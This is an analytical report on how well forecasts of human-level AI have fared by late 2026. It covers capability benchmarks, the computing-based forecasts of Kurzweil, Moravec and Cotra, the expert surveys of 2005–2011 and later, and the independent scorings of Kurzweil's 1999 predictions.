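The evaluation group METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

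AI has also solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. In October an OpenAI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that a researcher who had spent years on the conjecture thought the proof used a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). These results make it hard to argue that computers can only recombine what people already know.

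The models' weaknesses are less predictable. TASTE, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), measures how well models judge which of two AI safety research proposals is better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. Newer models did no better in November. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve without instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to the model. A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs, and a model that finishes a 27-hour task half the time can't yet do such tasks unsupervised.

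### Is this human-level AI?

People who consider these systems human-level can point out that no human could do everything they do, including writing software, drafting contracts and proving theorems. They can also argue that a person who is bad at puzzles can still be considered intelligent. Others reply that jobs consist of many connected tasks, so one missing ability can make all the others much less useful. For example, an assistant that can prove a theorem but can't tell which research is worth doing still needs someone to direct its work.

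Both sides mostly accept the same test results but disagree about whether to judge a system by its average ability or its weakest important ability, so more results may not end the argument.

Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI" from "full AGI", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can do the mental tasks most people typically perform, while full AGI can also produce exceptional work, such as new scientific theories and symphonies. He still gives minimal AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after it. The 2026 proofs don't fit this order very well, because AI produced exceptional work in mathematics before it could reliably do some ordinary tasks.

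| Definition | Met by December 2026? | What follows for the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Fools ordinary judges in a 5- or 15-minute text chat | Yes | Kurzweil's date held early and Kapor was wrong |
| Passes under the rules of the bet | Nobody has run the test | Kurzweil and Kapor both still have a chance |
| Does the mental tasks most people do (minimal AGI) | Arguably, for work on a computer | Legg's most likely year, 2025, was about right |
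| Covers the full range of human thought (full AGI) | No | None has come true |
| Exceeds human intelligence in general | No, only in some fields | Vinge has four more years |
| Reasons and handles the physical world like a person | No | Moravec's date stays open |

Goertzel's forecast fails on every line, since no system met even the easiest definition by 2016.

Some researchers would stop comparing AI with people. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a Cambridge research centre, summarises an article in *Science* that argues against measuring AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics made a similar complaint. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that doing so is only a proxy for the real aim of mathematics, which is understanding. These are good reasons to stop using human level as a target,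 but a forecaster who used the phrase in 2005 still has to be scored on it.

This report defines human-level AI as AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work. As of December 2026, it is probably a little too early to say that such AI exists. But people now seriously debate whether it does, which very few in 2005 expected by this date. Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts already look much better than those of anyone who expected no human-level AI this century.

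### The route they expected

Modern AI started from text. A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, that receives part of a document and estimates what comes next. Engineers first split the text into short pieces called tokens, x₁, x₂ and so on. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the average of

−log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model thought the right token very unlikely, the penalty is large. Over trillions of tokens, the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to pick up grammar, then facts, and eventually some of the reasoning that produced the text.

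A model trained this way continues documents but doesn't reliably follow instructions, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the steps that led to good scores more likely. From 2024 on, developers used this heavily on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer. That probably explains part of the unevenness, because no program can check whether a research proposal is good.

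Kurzweil's argument in 2005 depended on rapid progress in brain scanning, which contributed almost nothing to language models. He could still claim that these models owe something to the brain, because neural networks descend from simplified models of neurons that scientists drew up in the 1940s. Kapor was right to doubt the brain-scanning route, but that didn't help him in their bet.

Kurzweil deserves more credit for the idea that machines would learn from scanned books. Kapor singled out learning from text as the weak point of Kurzweil's plan, but it was the part that worked. Neither of them seems to have expected that a machine could get so far by reading alone.

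Legg came closest, since he was looking for general learning algorithms rather than trying to copy a brain. In 2011, he expected the telling sign to be a machine that could learn many different games from raw images and apply what it learned in one game to another. DeepMind spent years on games, but learning from text came first, and reinforcement learning turned out to be most useful afterward.

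Moravec expected robots to master movement and perception over several decades and human reasoning last, but he had the order backwards. In 2026 AI proves famous conjectures, but few robots can tidy an unfamiliar house. Goertzel's design differed most from the AI that was actually built. He and his colleagues decided how the parts of a mind should fit together, whereas language models start with a fairly uniform network and learn most of their structure from data. Sandberg and Bostrom said only that AI might arrive before emulation and without it, and they were right.

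Even people close to the method that succeeded, neural networks, did not foresee how far it would go. The journalist Robert Wright interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the method, in 1983. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (2026), Wright admits that he did not grasp the power of Hinton's approach at the time, and asks whether Hinton did.

### From brain-sized computers to AI

Kurzweil and Moravec both inferred that human-level AI would arrive around the time computers matched the brain's processing power. Taken literally, the inference doesn't give a single date, because the answer depends on which computers are counted. A supercomputer passed Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 calculations per second in 2011, when AI was far below human level. Going by recent prices, $1,000 of computing won't reach that figure until the mid-2030s. The inference could be called correct if human-level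 AI arrived at any time in that quarter-century.

The forecasters also estimated only the computing needed to run a mind, but training a language model takes far more than running it. A model with a trillion active parameters does about two trillion operations per token. At 50 tokens a second, it needs about 10^14 operations per second, which is also Moravec's figure for the brain. The largest training runs of 2025 took roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, and a computer running at Moravec's speed would have needed about 160,000 years for one of them. The date therefore depended on whether companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model, and the forecasters couldn't predict that from the power of $1,000 computers.

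The dates might still have been useful, because progress in AI may depend largely on computing power. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 transcript*, Kurzweil said that nobody had large language models earlier because computing wasn't cheap enough. Moravec argued in 1998 that AI programs had run on machines of about the same speed for decades, and that AI would start to improve once researchers got faster ones. With more computing, researchers can test more ideas, and simple methods that failed on small machines begin to work. The computer scientist Rich Sutton similarly observed in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which exploit more computing had repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. If that is right, a forecaster can roughly predict when AI will improve even while being wrong about which software will work.

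Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his view of human-level AI around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's 1999 book. He concluded that computing and data would both grow exponentially for decades, which would make algorithms that could use large amounts of both increasingly valuable. This fairly describes what happened, although he gave the account with hindsight. Because he formed his view after reading Kurzweil, their dates are not independent successes.

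Luck could explain more of these forecasts' success than their admirers usually allow. Timelines Wiki lists earlier dates from people at least as distinguished: Turing expected machines to answer questions like humans by 2000, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected them to do any work a man can do by 1985, and the statistician I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. With enough forecasts spread over a century, a few will be close to the right year by chance, and people remember those.

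Kurzweil's date also stayed the same when his inputs changed. His dates for when $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain ranged from 2019 to 2025. In 2024 he told Science Friday that he had "figured we needed about a trillion calculations per second" to match people, and that this would happen in 2029. That is 20,000 times less than his old figure of 2 × 10^16, a difference that would take about 25 years to cover at recent rates of improvement. He may have misspoken, but if such a large change leaves the forecast at 2029, the calculation can't have had much influence on it.

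Luck probably explains only part of Kurzweil's precision. Someone who took the hardware trend seriously in 2000 had a reason to expect great progress in the 2020s in particular, unlike sceptics who ignored it. The trend seems to have been a good enough guide to the right few decades, and the rest of his precision was likely luck.

### The biological anchors model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a much more careful version of the inference. Her model forecasts "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from an estimate that the brain runs at about 10^15 FLOPS, but used several comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train an equivalent system. A brain performs around 10^24 operations from birth to about age 32. All the nervous systems in the history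 of evolution may have performed about 10^41. Other anchors, based on how neural networks learn, lie in between.

The model then estimates when somebody could afford each amount, given falling prices, rising budgets and more efficient algorithms. This corrected two of Kurzweil's mistakes, leaving out training and assuming a $1,000 budget. A weighted average of the anchors gave an even chance of transformative AI by around 2050.

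Cotra's lowest anchor, the estimate for a human upbringing, was too low. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, was trained with more computing than that, about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, and was clearly not human-level. It is now debatable whether models trained with a few hundred times as much computing as PaLM are human-level, which suggests that the amount needed is near the bottom of Cotra's enormous range.

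Cotra's 2050 date already looks late. In August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, she changed it to about 2040. Metaculus forecasters later gave a 96% chance of human-machine intelligence parity before 2040, although parity is a less demanding milestone than AI that transforms the world.

Much of the error in Cotra's forecast seems to come from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for language models had been halving about every eight months. Over six years, the slower rate cuts the requirement about fivefold and the faster one about 500-fold. Readers discussing the model on the blog Astral Codex Ten repeated the warning that misestimating one parameter can ruin the whole project.

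Yudkowsky had objected to the whole approach in the 2021 essay containing his imagined conversation with Moravec. He argued that AI doesn't use computing power the way a brain does, so we can't estimate how much a particular AI method will need from how much the brain uses, and that the next discovery could change the amount needed. On this view, correcting one bad number would not have fixed the model.

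Correcting the obvious errors in Kurzweil's calculation moved the forecast date for human-level AI about twenty years later, to a point that now looks less accurate than his. This also casts doubt on Kurzweil's method, because if the brain's computing power really fixed the date, the corrections should have made the forecast more accurate. A defender of the method could reasonably blame the estimate of algorithmic progress, but Kurzweil had no better estimate to explain why his forecast came closer.

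## Expert surveys from 2005 to 2011

In at least five polls between 2005 and 2011, groups of people estimated when machines would match or surpass human intelligence. The median of a group's estimates, which is the middle one when they are put in order, should depend less on luck or eccentricity than a single person's forecast. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) collects the results of these and later surveys.

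| Poll | Who answered | What they put a date on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge (reported in 2005) | 26 contributors to US reports on converging technologies | The computing power and knowledge to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" | Median 2085 |
| AI@50 (2006) | 123 people at an AI conference | Machines that simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% more than 50 years, 41% never |
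| Klein (2007) | 888 people online | AI surpasses human-level intelligence | About half said before 2050 |
| AGI-09 (2009) | 21 people at a conference on general AI | AI passes the Turing test | 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 |
| Winter Intelligence (2011) | 35 people at an Oxford conference | AI can replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2150 |

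None of the middle dates has arrived yet. But Bainbridge's panel also dated 75 other things, and many of those can be scored.

### Five polls, five questions

William Sims Bainbridge and Roco, who had edited the 2002 National Science Foundation report, also edited a follow-up volume, *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* (2006). For an appendix to it, Bainbridge listed 76 applications that the earlier volumes had often mentioned. He asked 26 of the contributors when each would be substantially achieved and how beneficial it would be on a scale from 0 to 10. He warned that nobody could expect them to predict the dates accurately. According to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, few of the contributors seem to have worked in AI.

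The AI@50 poll took place in July 2006 at a Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years since the summer project that gave the field its name. The audience voted with wireless handsets. The organisers didn't publish the results, but *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes some of them. Only 23 of the 123 voters thought machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 50 years, and nine of them thought it could happen within 25.

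Accounts differ on who these voters were. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) calls them a handpicked group of academic AI researchers. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher cited in AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, suggests that many were probably college students. Müller, who was there, describes many prominent researchers, including every surviving participant from 1956, as well as graduate students and a few theorists.

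Muehlhauser also suspected that some voters took "every aspect" to include consciousness, and another result supports him. When 110 people voted on when anyone would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, only 15 said never. If they were drawn from the same 123 people, at least 22 of the 50 who had ruled out simulating every aspect of intelligence still expected that understanding to come, so they must have taken "every aspect" to include something more than thought.

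Bruce Klein's poll was the largest and the least informative. Klein, a futurist, worked at Novamente, Ben Goertzel's AI company, and at the Singularity Institute. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes the 888 respondents as "friends" of an unspecified kind. Klein's question also set a higher bar than most, since a machine had to surpass people, not just equal them.

Goertzel also helped to run the AGI-09 survey. In March 2009, he and his colleagues questioned 21 people in Washington, 17 of whom were doing AI research. They asked about four milestones, and the median respondent gave an even chance of AI solving problems like a third-grade pupil (aged about nine) by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-quality science by 2045. The fourth milestone was superhuman intelligence, which everyone expected to come last or at the same time as the others. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*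 notes that the organisers told people who asked about the Turing test to imagine an hour-long version, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute one through trickery.

In January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom handed out a similar form at a conference in Oxford and got 35 back, a response rate of about 41%. Their *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) has the most demanding definition of human-level AI of the five surveys. The AI had to be able to substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. When respondents gave the year by which such AI had an even chance of existing, the middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two people thought such AI was impossible.

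### Bainbridge's list in 2026

The panel's median dates for 41 of the 76 applications were 2025 or earlier, so more than half the list is now due. Much of the list can't be scored. All six of the most general items use the word "greatly", as in the forecast that converging technologies would greatly strengthen national security by 2020. Others were already partly true when the panel dated them. The memory item had a median of 2050, but it gave "external electronic storage" as one way to improve human cognition, and people already had that in hard disks.

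The table covers 13 of the more checkable items.

| Median | Forecast, shortened | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Instant access to information anywhere, tailored to the individual | Held about eight years late, for people with internet access |
| 2015 | Modified biochemistry gives soldiers more endurance and better survival | Failed |
| 2020 | Sensory replacement, such as turning images into sound, helps disabled people | Held on time |
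| 2025 | Many people carry a personal AI adviser that understands their emotions | Held on time |
| 2025 | Technology compensates for many disabilities and eradicates some altogether | Failed on eradication |
| 2030 | Fast, broadband brain-machine interfaces transform factory work, driving and war | Not yet due, almost certain to fail |
| 2030 | Devices connected to the nervous system significantly enhance performance | Not yet due, unlikely for healthy people |
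| 2035 | Anyone's genome can be sequenced, so genetic differences in performance are fully understood | Sequencing held about 20 years early; understanding not yet due |
| 2035 | 3D printers are widely used for economical local manufacturing | Held more than 15 years early |
| 2035 | Assistive technologies largely overcome blindness, deafness and immobility | Not yet due, unlikely for blindness |
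| 2045 | Soldiers control vehicles and weapons instantly by thought | Not yet due |
| 2050 | A complete map of the connections in the human brain | Not yet due, probably too early |
| 2085 | Computing power and knowledge to build machines equivalent to the human brain | Not yet due, probably decades too late for AI |

Some of these verdicts are generous. Search engines gave people quick access to information well before 2015, but chatbots, which tailor the answer to the person asking, spread only from late 2022. About a quarter of the world's people are still offline. Sensory replacement gets credit because phone apps began describing a blind user's surroundings aloud around 2017, though software that reads text aloud is much older than the survey.

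The panel's most impressive success was its forecast of an AI adviser, a highly personalised system that helps people understand their own feelings and choices. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people had a chatbot on their phone that could remember earlier conversations, and many asked it about their relationships and decisions. Recognising emotions seems enough to meet the forecast, even if a chatbot doesn't understand them, because the rest of the forecast is about what the system does for its user.

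### Early for bodies, late for machines

The panel's forecasts were most accurate for information technology that people carry or wear. They were much too cautious about 3D printing and genome sequencing. By 2018 the aircraft-engine maker GE had printed 30,000 fuel nozzles, and hobbyists could buy a 3D printer for a few hundred dollars.

The panel was too hopeful about anything that has to work inside a body. Armies today keep soldiers awake mostly with drugs they already had in 2005. The panel's 2035 forecast for disabilities is closest to coming true for deafness, because cochlear implants work well for many people. The best retinal implant so far restores only some reading ability, and only to people with one kind of blindness. As for controlling vehicles by thought, in 2015 the head of DARPA, the US military's research agency, revealed that a paralysed woman with a brain implant had flown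 a fighter jet in a simulator. That leaves two decades to get from one patient in a laboratory to soldiers in combat. But soldiers have working hands, so the objection to surgery on other healthy users applies to them too.

The panel's answers about interfaces are also inconsistent. The broadband item, with a median of 2030, includes controlling cars and ensuring military superiority, yet the median for soldiers controlling vehicles by thought was 2045. The reason may be that the soldier item requires instant control, even before a command has fully formed in the soldier's mind, or that people answered each item by its general tone. The panel also expected implants to enhance people's senses and movements by 2030, five years before it expected technology to have largely overcome blindness, deafness and immobility. That order seems reversed, since restoring a sense usually comes before improving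 on it.

Still, polling the contributors produced a better forecast than the vision they had helped to write. The 2002 report predicted broadband interfaces by 2022. When Bainbridge put almost the same sentence to individual contributors, their median answer was 2030. That date will very probably be wrong too, but it is closer. An institution's published vision may therefore be more optimistic than the people behind it, and a simple poll can show this.

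The panel's largest error is probably the last item, on machines "functionally equivalent" to the human brain, though the wording allows two readings. If it means a machine that can do what a brain does, people already argue about whether AI has come close, about 60 years before the panel's median of 2085. If it means a working copy of the brain's own functions, 2085 could be about right, since emulation specialists' own margins of error extend past 2070. AI Impacts treats the item as a forecast of human-level AI, but panelists who worked in neuroscience or nanotechnology might well have read it the other way, and nobody asked them which reading they used.

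The same 26 people were more optimistic about molecular machines, which they expected to be solving global problems by 2050. Many had spent their careers in biology, materials or cognitive science, and may have assumed that building a machine as capable as a brain would first require decades more brain research. That would also explain why they expected a complete map of the brain's connections 35 years before such a machine.

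### The genome item

The full forecast is that reading anyone's genome will be feasible and affordable, "so we will fully understand genetic variations in human performance".

The first half came true quickly. In 2005 sequencing one person's genome cost more than $10 million. In 2014 the manufacturer Illumina announced machines that could do it for about $1,000, and by 2022 the price was around $200. At that price, sequencing everyone alive would cost about $1.6 trillion, less than a fifth of the world's annual health care spending. Nobody has tried, but in 2025 the British government announced a plan to sequence every newborn in England within ten years. The panel could hardly have foreseen the fall in price, because it depended on machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once, and the first of these went on sale only in 2005.

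The second half is far from true. In 2022 geneticists used data from three million people to predict how long someone stays in education, a rough stand-in for one kind of performance. Their scores accounted for 12 to 16% of the differences between people. Many genes each have a tiny effect, and upbringing and chance matter too.

The whole item could count as a success 20 years early or as a likely failure, depending on how strictly it is scored. The median is ambiguous too, because a respondent who expected cheap sequencing in 2015 and full understanding in 2060 could give only one date. The median of 2035 may therefore be a compromise between two forecasts that nobody made separately. The word "so" is also a mistake, because it implies that reading the parts is enough to explain what they do. Forecasters made the same mistake about wiring maps and brain simulations.

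### Enthusiasts, specialists and everyone else

The polls seem to show that people trying to build general AI gave the earliest dates, other AI researchers gave later ones, and technologists from other fields gave the latest. AI Impacts offers two reasons to expect early dates from people working on general AI. People are more likely to work on a goal if they think it is close, and they usually underestimate how long their own projects will take. But the people working on general AI probably also know the most about it.

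The polls of 2005 to 2011 can't show how large this effect was, because each asked a different question. Müller and Bostrom came closer to measuring it in 2012 and 2013 by asking four groups the same question about when AI would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on general AI | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
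| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |

The enthusiasts' forecasts were only about ten years earlier than the leading researchers'. The true gap could be larger, because the Greek members and cited authors who replied may have been those most interested in the subject. But changing a question's wording can move forecasts by much more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median among AI researchers in a later survey moved by about 69 years when the question changed from machines doing every task better than people to machines doing every occupation. The two ideas are nearly the same, and the second may just have made people think of particular jobs. It is therefore risky to conclude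 that Bainbridge's technologists (2085) were 45 years more sceptical than the people at AGI-09 (2040).

The groups disagreed more about how human-level AI would be built than about when. In the general-AI group, 46% included whole brain emulation among the approaches that might contribute most, while none of the most-cited authors did. At Oxford in 2011, eight of 32 people thought the first human-level AI would most likely be a brain emulation or something very close to one. The rest split evenly between designs inspired by the brain and completely artificial ones. The most-cited authors were right to leave emulation out, but their date forecasts were no better than the other groups'.

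So far, the people most easily accused of optimism have made the closest forecasts, but even their dates look too late. Language models were passing much harder exams than a third-grade one by 2023, seven years before the AGI-09 median. The participant who warned that a program might pass such an exam through advances in language processing, without a child's intelligence, described fairly accurately how it happened. AI did mathematics of comparable importance to Nobel-winning science in 2026, almost two decades before the median. Nobody has run a large set of hour-long Turing tests, but the longest ones so far suggest that 2040 was also too late a date for passing the Turing test.

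The AGI-09 group was less perceptive about how this would happen. Most of them thought that even $100 billion a year would make little difference (some forms said $1 billion because of a typing error). They argued that general AI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers, and that big budgets would attract people more interested in money and administration. But AI improved so much largely because companies paid for enormous amounts of computing. In the group's defence, eight researchers at Google designed the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, in 2017, and a crash programme in 2009 might have backed the wrong approach. Most of the group also favoured designs that combined many techniques, as Goertzel's did, but these were not the ones that succeeded.

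This success shouldn't count for too much, because enthusiasts in the 1960s also gave early dates and were wrong. Self-selection for optimism is a reason to trust a group's date less, but it doesn't show that the true date is later.

### What the middle answer can tell you

If Bainbridge's 26 people had been a random sample of technologists, the median for all technologists would lie between the panel's 8th and 19th earliest answers about 97% of the time. Bainbridge published only the medians, so the width of that range is unknown. All 76 medians are years ending in 0 or 5, which suggests that most people gave round numbers.

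A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for selection. Klein had more than 30 times as many respondents as Bainbridge, but we can safely conclude only what his online acquaintances thought. Sandberg and Bostrom openly described their own survey as an informal poll of a self-selected group, and mentioned that some participants had come together and presumably shared the same views. Ten colleagues who have discussed a question for years may provide only two or three independent opinions.

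A median date that lies in the future also can't be right or wrong yet. If human-level AI arrived tomorrow, that wouldn't refute a respondent who had given it a 50% chance by 2040, since the forecast allowed for an early arrival. The dates for a 10% chance make a rough assessment possible. A straight line between the AGI-09 median dates for a 10% chance (2020) and a 50% chance (2040) gives a chance of a little under one in four by the end of 2026. The Oxford medians give less than one in ten. If sceptics and enthusiasts agreed that human-level AI had arrived in 2026, they could reasonably say that the AGI-09 group had thought it unlikely and the Oxford group very unlikely. Bainbridge, Klein and AI@50 can't be assessed this way because their respondents gave no probabilities.

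Intermediate milestones are another way to test a long-range forecast. Sandberg and Bostrom asked which milestone would convince people that human-level AI was at most five years away. Many respondents named an emulated mammal or a machine as intelligent as a rat, a dog or an ape, and nobody has built the emulations. But one respondent listed AI mathematicians as good as the best humans. By that standard, the proofs of 2026 mean that human-level AI will arrive by 2031, nineteen years before the poll's median.

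The Oxford form included one forecast that was soon settled, on whether IBM's Watson would win *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median estimate was 64.5%, and Watson won. This single short-term forecast is almost no evidence of how well the group could date events forty years away.

### Surveys after 2011

Later surveys of AI researchers used much larger samples. From 2016, most also used a stricter definition, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

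| Survey | Year for a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2059 | 40 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| LEAP expert panel, 2026 (different question) | 2050 | 24 |

The median hardly moved for six years, even though language models went from curiosities to programs that could write essays. *Forecasting AI Progress*, on the 2019 survey, reports that when people who had answered in 2016 were surveyed again, their combined date slipped from 2062 to 2076. The median then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two, in November 2022. A change of wording can't explain the shift, because the two surveys had almost the same questions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

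The researchers changed their forecasts after progress in their own field surprised them. That was sensible, but anyone relying on the 2022 survey would have had no advance warning of that progress.

The newest large survey was part of LEAP, a long-running panel of experts and highly accurate amateur forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the experts' median for AGI as 2050. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, summarises the panel's demanding definition of AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person. Panellists estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI had arrived, not when it would arrive, so a respondent who expected long arguments over definitions would have had to give a later date.

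LEAP collected these answers in April and May 2026, before AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. If the pattern of 2023 repeats, the experts will give earlier dates in the next round. The share who thought AI would most likely matter as much as a "technology of the century" had already risen, from 38% in the panel's first round to 53% in this one.

Shorter-term forecasts have also tended to lag behind progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Similarly, in the polls of the 2000s, people closer to the work gave earlier and apparently better dates. But 18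 months of unusually fast progress would favour optimists whatever their reasons, and so would the two decades since Bainbridge's survey.

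## Independent scorings of Ray Kurzweil's lists

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in hundreds of short statements about computers, schools, medicine, war and the arts. It is the largest body of dated forecasts from the period, with far more than the 76 applications that Bainbridge's panel dated. Several people have scored parts of it, and their results range from 7% to 94% right.

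| Scorer | Forecasts scored | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Volunteers on the website Youtopia, 2013 | 171 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 for various years up to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

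"Right" includes forecasts that the scorer called "essentially correct" or "weakly true". The remaining forecasts were partly correct or impossible to decide.

### Armstrong's two exercises

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, first scored ten randomly chosen 2009 forecasts himself. He found five at least partly true and four at least partly false, and couldn't classify the tenth. He then asked for volunteers on LessWrong and Reddit. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine of them did.

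Armstrong split the forecasts into 172 statements and gave them to each volunteer in a different random order. The volunteers made 531 judgements: 27% true, 15% weakly true, 11% "cannot decide", 14% weakly false and 32% false. One volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, judged all 172 statements and so made almost a third of the judgements, but counting each person equally hardly changes the result.

Under the instructions Armstrong published in *Assessing Kurzweil*, a forecast counted as true if it had come true in the United States by 2011, two years after its due date. Volunteers were not to mark a forecast down for being trivial, so "computers will get faster" would count as a success. But they were not to give vague statements the benefit of the doubt. A forecast had to be clear enough for someone in 1999 to profit from believing it.

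The Youtopia volunteers were harsher. They chose which statements to judge, and they worked without Armstrong's rule that each statement should be judged separately, so some may have marked down a correct statement because the one before it was wrong. Armstrong concluded in *Assessing Kurzweil* that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and reported the results in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. Armstrong told the volunteers to judge the world as it was in 2019, before the pandemic, and to rely on their own sense of any ambiguous words. Of 46 volunteers, 34 returned their answers, and 24 of those judged every statement. About 12% of the 34 volunteers' 3,078 judgements were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false".

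The lack of a two-year allowance this time probably explains little of the fall from 42% to 24%, because most of the false statements were still far from true in 2021. The longer wait matters more. If a quantity doubles every two years but a forecaster expects it to double every year, the forecast is 32 times too high after ten years and about 1,000 times too high after twenty.

### How Kurzweil counted

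On his January list, Kurzweil called 89 forecasts entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. On his October list, 115 were entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

Kurzweil defended the "essentially correct" group with a scene from a film he was making. In the scene, an AI fails the Turing test in 2029, so he loses his bet with Kapor, but it passes in 2033. He argued that his view of the future would still have been right, because his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. This is a reasonable argument that he understood AI better than his critics did, but the bet was about the date.

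Kurzweil expected a top supercomputer to reach 20 petaflops by 2009. The fastest machine at the end of that year ran at about 1.8 petaflops, roughly a tenth of his forecast. One critic called the forecast "laughably wrong", while Kurzweil replied that it was a few years off, since IBM would start running a 20-petaflop machine in 2012. A tenfold shortfall could amount to a few years' delay because supercomputers were then taking less than four years to become ten times faster. IBM's machine, Sequoia, did start up in 2012, so the forecast came true three years late. It would still have missed Armstrong's extended deadline.

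### The same sentence under different rules

Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 "intelligent roads" would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true. Scoring the statements separately gives this failed forecast 50%, while counting them as one forecast would give it zero.

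Splitting the text can also lower the forecaster's score. When three statements depend on a fourth that proves false, a scorer who counts sentences records four errors, while Kurzweil might record one. A reader who required every part of a statement to be right put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10–20%, compared with Armstrong's estimate of roughly half.

Kurzweil also forecast that in 2009 computer displays built into eyeglasses would project images into people's eyes. He counts this as correct because a few companies sold such displays, and he points out that he never said they would be common. Luu counts it as false because pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, so their existence ten years later doesn't make the forecast a success. It would probably also be false under Armstrong's rule, since anyone who had invested in display glasses because of the forecast would have waited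 a long time for customers.

A third forecast was that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, linked in a network. Kurzweil judged this essentially correct. He imagined someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player, a headset, a laptop and a printer, and added that chips with several processor cores would soon take the total past twelve. A commenter on Armstrong's results objected that a chip with several cores is still one computer. The commenter's reading is more natural, since the forecast doesn't mention processors.

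In IEEE Spectrum, Rennie complains more broadly that most of Kurzweil's forecasts have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". His best example is a forecast about cancer that leaves readers with a bolder claim than Kurzweil has to defend. In the main text of the 1999 book, Kurzweil says only that a new class of drugs will help reduce cancer. But the book also contains a conversation with an imaginary woman from the future, who tells him that such treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. He replies that this wasn't a prediction he was willing to make.

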